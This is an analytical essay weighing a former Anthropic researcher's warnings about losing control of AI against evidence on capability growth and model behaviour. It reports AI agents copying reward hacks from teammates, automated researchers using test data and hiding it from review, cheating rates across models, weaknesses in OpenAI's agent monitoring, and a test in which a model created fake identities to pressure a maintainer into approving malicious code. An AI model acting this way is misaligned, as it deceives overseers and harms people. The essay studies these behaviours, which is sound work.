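A model's behaviour can also change sharply without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly to test whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions prohibited writing code just to get past the faulty test.

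Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' earlier work, which labelled each piece as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut that number to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But when the cheat was already in the record as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

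Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round. When honest agents gave no warning, cheating among the others on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents without one.

This is the closest evidence to a released model changing its aims, but it doesn't show that happening. An agent that sees the word "accepted" may conclude that the rule no longer applies, or it may copy the only code that passes. Neither requires a new goal. The change also wore off easily. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's written notes,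 the figure fell to 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Agents' temporary habits could become permanent if a company trained its next model on work that the agents had done and an automatic check had accepted. Any cheating the check missed would become part of the training data. This would matter most in the kind of self-improvement Coxon fears, because people would check less of the work.

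The models differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. But the Opus 5.5 results are a good reason to doubt that companies are powerless to prevent copying.

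### How far developers can shape behaviour

The best direct evidence that developers can reduce bad behaviour comes from an experiment in which AI agents did the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking, in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each on the small model for about half an hour, and built on whatever scored best.

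The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. For example, a method that raises a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 90% has closed 75% of the gap to perfect honesty. For each problem, the agents had to improve the model's results on three to five tests, and the total score was zero if any test showed no improvement. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

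The agents improved all ten behaviours. The gains also appeared on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The best methods mostly still worked in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human safety researchers for seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents had an advantage, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the humans each had up to eight hours to write one proposal and could not revise it. Even so, an AI system that can do this for a few dollars an hour is useful.

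It also gives some support to the companies' plan to have AI systems help align later ones. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples, and the result came close to the released model's scores on the same ten problems. But monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of the automated researchers' 1,601 runs, such as using test data and hiding it from the review. Chen and colleagues excluded those runs, but they couldn't exclude any cheating that the monitors missed.

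OpenAI has tried rewarding good traits instead of fixing failures one at a time. It trained a model on realistic scenarios, rewarding truthfulness, willingness to accept correction and similar traits, and the model improved on several other tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on a smaller open model from OpenAI, which also became harder to talk into adopting a bad persona. They got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

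Tests of released models also provide evidence. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. The table gives rates from Gray Swan and InternetUA for eight of the 20 models.

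| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. A gap that large suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal, although the tracker can't show which ones. The results also count against the idea that models simply cheat more as they become more capable, since GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models in the world. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't have trained their models on those exact scenarios.

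Even if each agent had only a 0.8% chance of cheating on a task, the chance that at least one of 256 agents cheated would be about 87%, assuming that each did one task and they acted independently. Vaid's experiments, which did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, suggest that a single accepted cheat can then spread, at least among models that are prone to copying.

### From behaviour to goals

Both bodies of evidence are credible, and they don't conflict because they concern different things. Companies have real influence over how often a model misbehaves in situations they can test. Højmark and colleagues give a reason to worry about why a model behaves well, and no test score can settle that on its own.

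Suppose a company thinks its new model is equally likely to share the company's aims or to merely do what graders reward. If either kind of model would pass an honesty test 99% of the time, a pass leaves the odds even. Training away a failure has the same weakness, which was the point of Kokotajlo's "duct tape" remark. Chen and colleagues reduced that worry by using tests the agents had not seen, but a model good at guessing what a grader wants could do well on an unfamiliar test too.

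To separate the two, researchers need situations in which pleasing the grader and serving the developer lead to different actions, and the invented documents were one way to create them. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please, respectively, the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right target in most cases, but on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. These planted preferences may also be shallower than those a model acquires over a long training run. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) lists questions that people overseeing an AI model would ideally be able to ask, including whether it has "an objective it wouldn't admit to if asked directly". Steinhardt proposed building a system to answer such questions because no reliable one existed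 yet.

It is just as hard to infer a goal from a failure. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the worry that a habit of cheating would lead to worse problems where the stakes are higher. That worry is reasonable, but the habit need not come from a lasting desire to cheat. The agents in Vaid's experiments had the same weights and the same rule whether they cheated 7% or 94% of the time. An agent with a stable goal of beating the tests would also have cheated when it was alone. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments but cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs.

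Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that researchers may do better to describe models in terms of patterns that particular situations trigger and training strengthens or weakens. On that view, a single model can have separate patterns for pleasing graders, helping users and copying teammates without having any overall aim. Højmark and colleagues similarly treat reward-seeking as something a model does on a certain kind of task, and leave open whether the model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

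Whether a model has lasting goals matters for Coxon's forecasts. A model without them can still cause a disaster, but people usually have a chance to recover from an accident. A takeover like the one in *AI 2027* is harder to explain without a system that pursues the same goals for months and across many copies of itself. The experiments are much better evidence for the risk of accidents than for the risk of a lasting plan, though a system that hid such a plan well might produce much the same test results.

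### Would these results hold for superintelligence?

Some trends are encouraging. The latest OpenAI models cheat very little. Chen and colleagues' methods carried over to larger models, and more capable AI researchers should find better ones. But the largest increase in Chen and colleagues' main tests was from a small model to one 4.7 times its size, which doesn't show whether the methods would work on a superintelligence.

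More capable models may also be harder to test. Højmark and colleagues found that when GPT-5.5's instructions said the grader and the user wanted different things, the model treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user. Their invented documents avoided that problem, but they are unsure whether the method will keep working, because a more capable model might realise that someone has planted a belief in it. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that more capable models could cheat in ways that are more harmful and harder to detect, so the consequences could grow even if the rate of cheating stayed the same.

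The larger obstacle is that people have to be able to recognise a good answer. Chen and colleagues chose deception, flattery and the rest partly because benchmarks for them already existed, so a wrong result would show up in the score. They left out tasks where flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's mistakes through. Aligning superintelligence would involve many such tasks, and Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for it. If a superintelligent system proposed a way to train its successor, people might not be able to tell whether the proposal was sound or only looked sound. They could ask another AI system to check it. Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor, but it was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that was doing the research.

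## Does the pace of AI progress support his dates?

Evidence published in November 2026 makes Coxon's dates more credible than they were when he gave them. AI models can complete much longer tasks than they could a year earlier, and they seem to be speeding up Anthropic's work on their successors. But a loss of control depends not only on AI's capabilities but also on how much companies allow it to do and whether anyone can stop it, and those conditions take time to develop. The evidence therefore fits his warnings about the end of the decade better than his warning about the end of 2027.

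### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers measure how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then give the same tasks to a model and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as the human completion time rises. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

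On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. A 27-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing a job that would take a skilled person 27 hours, or more than three working days, though the model may finish much sooner.

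METR's curve assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for models by the same amount. Fithian (2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that it fails for short tasks. A 30-minute task was hardly any harder for models than a 2-minute one, so extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in time horizons was therefore less impressive than it looked. Above 30 minutes the assumption held up fairly well, and all the growth since March 2025 has been in that range.

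The estimates of how long each task takes a human are uncertain too. METR averages the successful human attempts at each task and treats the result as exact, although some people failed and some tasks have only an estimated time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty in the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time matters more for a forecast, because an error of 2.3 times is only 1.2 doublings and would move any date on the trend by about four months.

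The largest gap in METR's measurements is judgement. Developers can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because software can check the answers, but such training is harder for decisions such as which research direction to pursue. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on hard-to-score tasks, so the weakness may not last.

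This weakness counts against Coxon's argument because it slows the automation of research, which needs good judgement about what to try. But it also supports his argument, because designing evaluations is part of how people find out whether a model is safe. If AI gets better at building models sooner than at testing them, safety work will fall further behind.

### Where the trend leads

The period from 20 November 2026 to the end of 2027 is a little over 13 months, long enough for 3.7 doublings at METR's latest rate. The period to the end of 2029 is long enough for 10.4 doublings. The table also gives the result for a doubling every seven months, METR's original estimate for 2019 to early 2025.

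| Date | Time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | Time horizon, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| End of 2027 | 350 hours | 100 hours |
| End of 2028 | 3,600 hours | 330 hours |
| End of 2029 | 36,000 hours | 1,100 hours |

At 2,000 hours a year, 36,000 hours is 18 working years. This figure is best read as a sign that, if the trend continues, task length will stop being much of an obstacle before the end of the decade. It shouldn't be taken literally, because nobody has timed a person on an 18-year task, and teams usually do work of that size. On the slower trend, models in 2029 would be able to do about half a year's work, which is still a lot.

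The figure for the end of 2027 is about two months of full-time work, again with only a 50% chance of success. That may not be enough to automate even the coding at an AI company. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo had come to think that automating the coding would take a horizon of about one year at 80% reliability. At METR's latest rate, the 50% horizon would reach 2,000 hours, or about one year of full-time work, around October 2028. The 80% horizon would reach that length later.

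So the trend in time horizons would have to speed up to put automated AI research in 2027. The AI Futures Project had also become wary of relying on the trend. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon would correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI was speeding up software engineers at AI companies.

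### Progress at Anthropic

METR's other finding is evidence that progress is speeding up. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

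The main public measure of AI progress is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in nearly two.

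The estimate depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

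METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but the public must now rely on METR's judgement on one of the most important points in the debate.

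The finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also concedes that the public models alone could support a different interpretation, that progress jumped once with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased models make this hard to believe.

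Doubling the overall pace of AI progress implies a much larger change in researchers' work. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.

Better algorithms in turn require both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. With the same computing power, doubling the pace then takes four times the effective labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

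The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If labour counted for two-thirds and experiments for one-third, tripling the pace would take only about five times the labour. Cotra, who works at METR, did not work on the assessment or see its unredacted version. Still, a large speedup of this kind fits Coxon's account that he spent his last months at Anthropic trying to automate his own job.

### Anthropic's threshold

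Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation is a plausible cause.

In its August risk report, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but still short of double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and thought the speedup might already have exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

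Anthropic then wrote in the papers for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Cotra interpreted the policy and METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already met the threshold on the evidence of current progress.

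METR's measurement is better evidence of the pace than the announcement, which is a forecast of the speed the company expected to reach, made while it was selling shares. Fast progress attracts investors, although a company also has legal reasons to disclose risks early. The announcement does show that Coxon's former employer officially expected the acceleration he had warned about two months earlier.

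### Was the world on track for *AI 2027*?

Coxon told the Journal on 8 September that the world was on track for many of the most aggressive scenarios. The best public comparison then available was less favourable to him. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, though most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, its explosive year would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. In July they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

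On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR's assessment was right, AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. They concluded that this would put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

A rougher calculation gives a smaller lead. In the scenario, AI speeds up only the algorithmic half of progress, so an overall factor of 1.7 means that algorithms are improving about 2.4 times as fast. The scenario's figures for algorithms are 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so Anthropic was roughly on schedule in October. Either result supports Coxon's "on track", and he had seen work inside the company that most outsiders had not. But his claim went beyond the public evidence available when he made it.

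The same authors have moved their dates both later and earlier since they published the scenario. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was late 2029, and in April he moved it to mid-2028. In August, his median for a further step, the automation of AI research as a whole, was still the end of 2028. Since November, everyone who wrote the latest update has thought that step likely to come in 2027.

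| Who, and when in 2026 | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Median of mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo, August | Automated researchers are worth more to a company than the world's best human researchers working without AI | Median of the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | The same | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
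| Benjamin Todd, November | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research, then does nearly all of it | Mid-2027, then plausibly the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI, September | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | March 2028, as a goal |
| Cotra, November | Superintelligence | Within a year, if the acceleration compounds |

The entries are different kinds of claims. OpenAI's date is a target, and Todd, whose post Mowshowitz quotes, was extending a trend line through Anthropic's data. Cotra calls the one-year figure a naive extrapolation. The November entries all rest on evidence from inside Anthropic, so they aren't independent. If METR has overestimated the acceleration there, most of them will be wrong.

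Nobody in the table gives a date for losing control. Even full automation of research, as Lifland and colleagues define it, only means that a company would prefer its AI researchers to the best human ones if it had to choose. The company could still use both, and keep people in charge of what the AI researchers do.

### What AI does in real research

Benchmarks usually consist of tidy tasks with clear answers, but research is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how its staff use agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at monitoring training runs, with a 79% success rate, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model efficiently.

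In an earlier post under the same title, on 6 September, OpenAI had announced that it now had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two statements are compatible, because a system can complete some three-day tasks and still fail at more than half of the three-hour ones. But the November figures give a better idea of how reliable such a system is in practice.

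*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues against forecasts like those of *AI 2027*. Its main evidence is a comparison between the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google and the length that benchmarks would predict for the same models. The prediction is 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam's numbers imply that the actual length is around ten minutes at each company.

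That is a serious objection to treating a 27-hour horizon as a description of ordinary work. But part of the gap may come from the tasks themselves. Somebody has checked the tasks in a benchmark, while researchers sometimes ask for things that are impossible or too vague to do. If 15% of their requests are like that, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% are, it has to succeed at all of the others. Naam discusses this possibility and another, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google.

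The gap between the two lines also matters less than it seems if both rise at the same rate, because it then amounts to a fixed delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest pace. That delay would make a loss of control by the end of 2027 much less likely but would still leave ample time for one by the end of 2029.

Slower growth in real work would undermine both dates, and Naam argues that the data show this too. OpenAI's internal task length grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. But METR expects a single doubling to take about four months, so this period is too short to establish a trend. If the next two or three sets of figures from OpenAI show the same slow growth, Naam's argument will be the stronger one. He also wants Anthropic to publish similar data, which would help settle whether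 its faster progress on benchmarks carries over to its research.

### Will computing power slow it down?

Even excellent AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. People concluded from METR's findings that AI will soon automate AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the findings strongly support the first conclusion but only moderately support the second.

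The second requires a feedback loop in which better models supply more research labour, the labour produces more useful research, and the research produces better models. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than it had seemed. The middle link is doubtful because extra researchers add less if they have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. On Cotra's square-root assumption, a hundredfold increase in labour makes discovery only ten times as fast if computing power stays the same. If research depends on experiments more than this assumption implies, the gain is smaller.

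So far the limit has not had much effect. Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, largely through extra labour from AI, and Davidson thinks this is enough to rule out the strongest versions of the argument. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That year covers most of the time up to Coxon's first date. The limit may still appear later, especially if some important algorithms only work, or can only be discovered, in much larger training runs. Companies would then have to wait for new chips and data centres, however clever their AI researchers were.

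### From automated research to a loss of control

If Lifland and colleagues are right, and the automation of AI research is equally likely to arrive at any point in 2027, that leaves six months on average before the end of the year. In those months the automated researchers would have to produce much more capable models, those models would have to act against people's wishes, and people would have to fail to stop them. In *AI 2027*, most of this happens between September and December, and even then people could probably still shut the system down. On this timetable, a loss of control by Coxon's earliest date is possible, but only if nearly everything happens about as fast as it can. The same events would have two to three years to happen by the end of 2029.

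AI systems would also need much more independence than they have now. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". OpenAI said in its September post that people there still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Companies could hand over those decisions well after AI becomes capable of making them, or never. Competition pushes them to do it sooner, as Coxon argued.

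A longer time horizon also doesn't give a model a motive to escape human control. A model that can do two months of work may spend all of it on what its developer asked for. The experiments on reward-seeking and cheating give reasons to worry about what models will do when nobody is checking, but they are weak evidence of a lasting plan. Even without such a plan, a more capable model can take more harmful steps towards an ordinary goal. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. The model manipulated a person to finish a task, and a system would probably have to do this on a much larger scale to escape control.

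Oversight would have to fail as well, and here the evidence is closer to Coxon's view. In a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitored the company's own AI agents up to 21 July. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones affecting systems in use, but METR has not verified this. Monitoring can improve quickly once someone finds the weaknesses, but it is less reassuring that outsiders had to find them at one of the best-resourced AI companies, six weeks before OpenAI announced its research intern.

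### The case against the dates

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI forecasts, answered Coxon's CNN interview in September with an essay titled "No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030". The title is a reasonable reply to the most alarming headlines, since none of the measurements from November comes close to showing that everyone will be dead by then. But Coxon said that AI "could" kill everyone by 2030, and the 10% that TMZ attributed to him for the next ten years implies that humanity will most likely survive past that date. He and Marcus could agree with the title and still disagree about whether the danger is large enough to justify slowing down.

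Coxon used two areas, security and mathematics, to show how capable AI had become. Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender (2026), two prominent critics of AI companies' claims, dispute both examples in an opinion piece for the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review. They argue that the summer's hacking incidents were fundamentally security failures and that the mathematical results were less novel than they appeared. In their view, talk of "runaway" models shifts responsibility from the companies to their products.

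They have a point about security. Anthropic had connected its test environments to the internet by mistake, and a better-run test would have kept the models in. This weakens the incidents as evidence that AI can defeat a determined defender. It does much less to show that people will stay in control, because the same companies will test the next models under at least as much pressure to hurry. Anyone who predicts safety on these grounds has to assume that the companies' security will improve faster than their models.

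The argument about mathematics has held up less well, because OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which Coxon cited, settled one of the most famous open questions in the field. Success in mathematics is still weak evidence of how well AI will choose research directions or run an organisation. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

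Coxon would probably agree with Gebru and Bender about who is responsible. He told the Council that the companies were extremely reckless. Holding them responsible is consistent with warning about loss of control, because a company can lose control of a model through carelessness.

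## How well placed was he to know?

Coxon was well placed to report what his colleagues believed and how they used AI in their own work. He knew less about how the companies made their biggest decisions. His views on when people might lose control of AI, and what governments should do about it, were mostly forecasts like anyone else's. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the 2030 date, but he also thinks Coxon can speak with authority on some points while others fall outside his expertise. He complains that the media rarely distinguish between them.

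| Claim | What Coxon could observe | What he had to infer |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI fear it could kill everyone | What colleagues at two companies told him | How common the fear is among people he never spoke to |
| The companies are acting irresponsibly | Daily work around him | How executives decide what to train and release |
| Developers don't understand what drives a model's behaviour | How pretraining works, and how models react to tests | How later training shapes a model's goals |
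| People could lose control by the end of 2027 | How much research AI could already do | Nearly everything else |
| Companies and governments should slow down | Colleagues' attitudes to the race | Whether competitors and other countries would comply |

### What he could see from his job

His best evidence is about other people's beliefs. He wrote of executives and senior researchers, "I hear the same people express fear privately" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). He was reporting conversations, and three years is long enough to hear many of them. But worried people tend to talk to other worried people, so he may have overestimated how common the fear was. Marcus considers the thread useful evidence of what staff at the two companies think, though it presumably doesn't reflect the views of all of them.

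Coxon could also see how people around him worked, so he was in a position to know whether, as he told the Council, staff no longer check AI-written code very carefully. He was probably seldom in the room when executives decided which model to train next, but some of the evidence on those decisions is public and doesn't depend on his word. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员辞职 批评AI安全竞赛 两家公司均未负责任行事* (2026), a Chinese report on his resignation, Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if the risks became too high. In February 2026 it weakened the promise, and would now delay development only if it was in the lead and the risk of catastrophe was significant. This makes the company's caution depend on its competitors, as Coxon complained.

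His work on pretraining left him well placed to judge how a model gets its abilities, but less well placed to judge how it gets its goals. The experiments on cheating and reward-seeking mostly concern reinforcement learning (RL), which comes after pretraining. When he asked researchers whether they wanted to start a superintelligent "RL run", he was asking about a stage outside his specialty.

He did have an advantage in judging the pace of progress, because he had worked with Anthropic's internal tools and had tried to automate his own job. METR's finding in November that the company had roughly doubled its pace surprised many outsiders, but it would have surprised Coxon less. Predicting a date for losing control from the pace of progress takes further assumptions, and training models for three years doesn't make a person much better at judging those.

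Coxon was even less well placed to judge policy. He could tell governments that many researchers felt trapped in the race and might welcome a way out, but people who study China are better able to judge whether it would keep to an agreement.

### The colleagues who backed him

Evan Hubinger is Coxon's most important supporter because he leads alignment science at Anthropic. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* gives the fullest text of his posts. In them, he backed Coxon and put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but called the risk from present models low. He also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet to align superintelligence.

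Hubinger's admission about the plan deserves more weight than the percentage, because he was describing the state of his own field at his own company, and the description was unflattering to both. The Next Web pointed out that he was the person responsible for the work and was speaking on the record.

He had expressed his views before the excitement over Coxon's thread. Writing as evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones. He had adapted that essay from a document for Anthropic staff, so they had seen the argument almost a year before Coxon resigned.

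Samuel Marks wrote in similar terms. Nolan reports that Marks said companies keep building something they fear because of commercial pressure and the worry that "less responsible" competitors will build it anyway. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

This strongly supports part of what Coxon said. Hubinger's description of Anthropic as "trying its best" is kinder to the company than Coxon's charge that neither company was acting responsibly. In the remarks quoted, none of the three men mentions losing control by the end of 2027.

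### Why agreement confirms the belief better than the forecast

If Coxon says that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone, and Hubinger replies that he believes it, Hubinger has confirmed that the claim is true of him. Each colleague who says the same is another example. But a second person's agreement with a forecast adds much support only if he has evidence or reasoning that the first forecaster lacked.

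Hubinger, Marks and Benton work at the same company and have probably read many of the same papers. Hubinger thanks Marks and Benton in his 2025 essay for discussing it with him, so the three had discussed much of this together.

As an invented example, suppose an outsider gives a forecast a 10% chance of being right and thinks one expert's agreement should double the odds. If three experts reached their views independently, their agreement would multiply the odds by eight and raise the outsider's estimate to 47%. If all three relied on the same argument, their agreement would only double the odds, raising the estimate to 18%. These three presumably fall somewhere in between, since each also has research experience of his own.

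Some of the agreement inside Anthropic may also reflect who applied to work there. A company with a reputation for safety attracts people who already worry about AI, as it attracted Coxon. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, notes that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, has for years encouraged people who want to have a big impact to take jobs at the leading AI companies and change them from within. But the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers found that the worry goes well beyond one company's safety staff.

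The size of the public reaction is much weaker evidence. Coxon's thread reached 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Jan Leike's 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI drew 6.1 million, although Leike was more senior and made much the same complaint. Lichtenberg suggests that the public had become more willing to listen, partly because of anger about data centres. He also cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, gives the simpler explanation that frightening claims attract attention.

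The insiders' agreement is still some evidence for Coxon's forecast. The forecast would have been much less credible if Anthropic's alignment researchers had read the thread and called it nonsense.

### Amodei, Altman and Musk on slowing down

The heads of three AI companies soon partly agreed with Coxon. Dario Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," paddo reports. According to Izaguirre, Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all agreed that AI development needs to slow down.

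These men know far more than Coxon did about what their companies plan to build, so it matters that none of them dismissed him. But an executive loses little by favouring a slowdown that would bind competitors too. Amodei later published a plan to keep building, paddo notes. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model at the time. Nolan reports that the training started on 28 August, a little over a week before Jakub Pachocki published his post favouring a slowdown.

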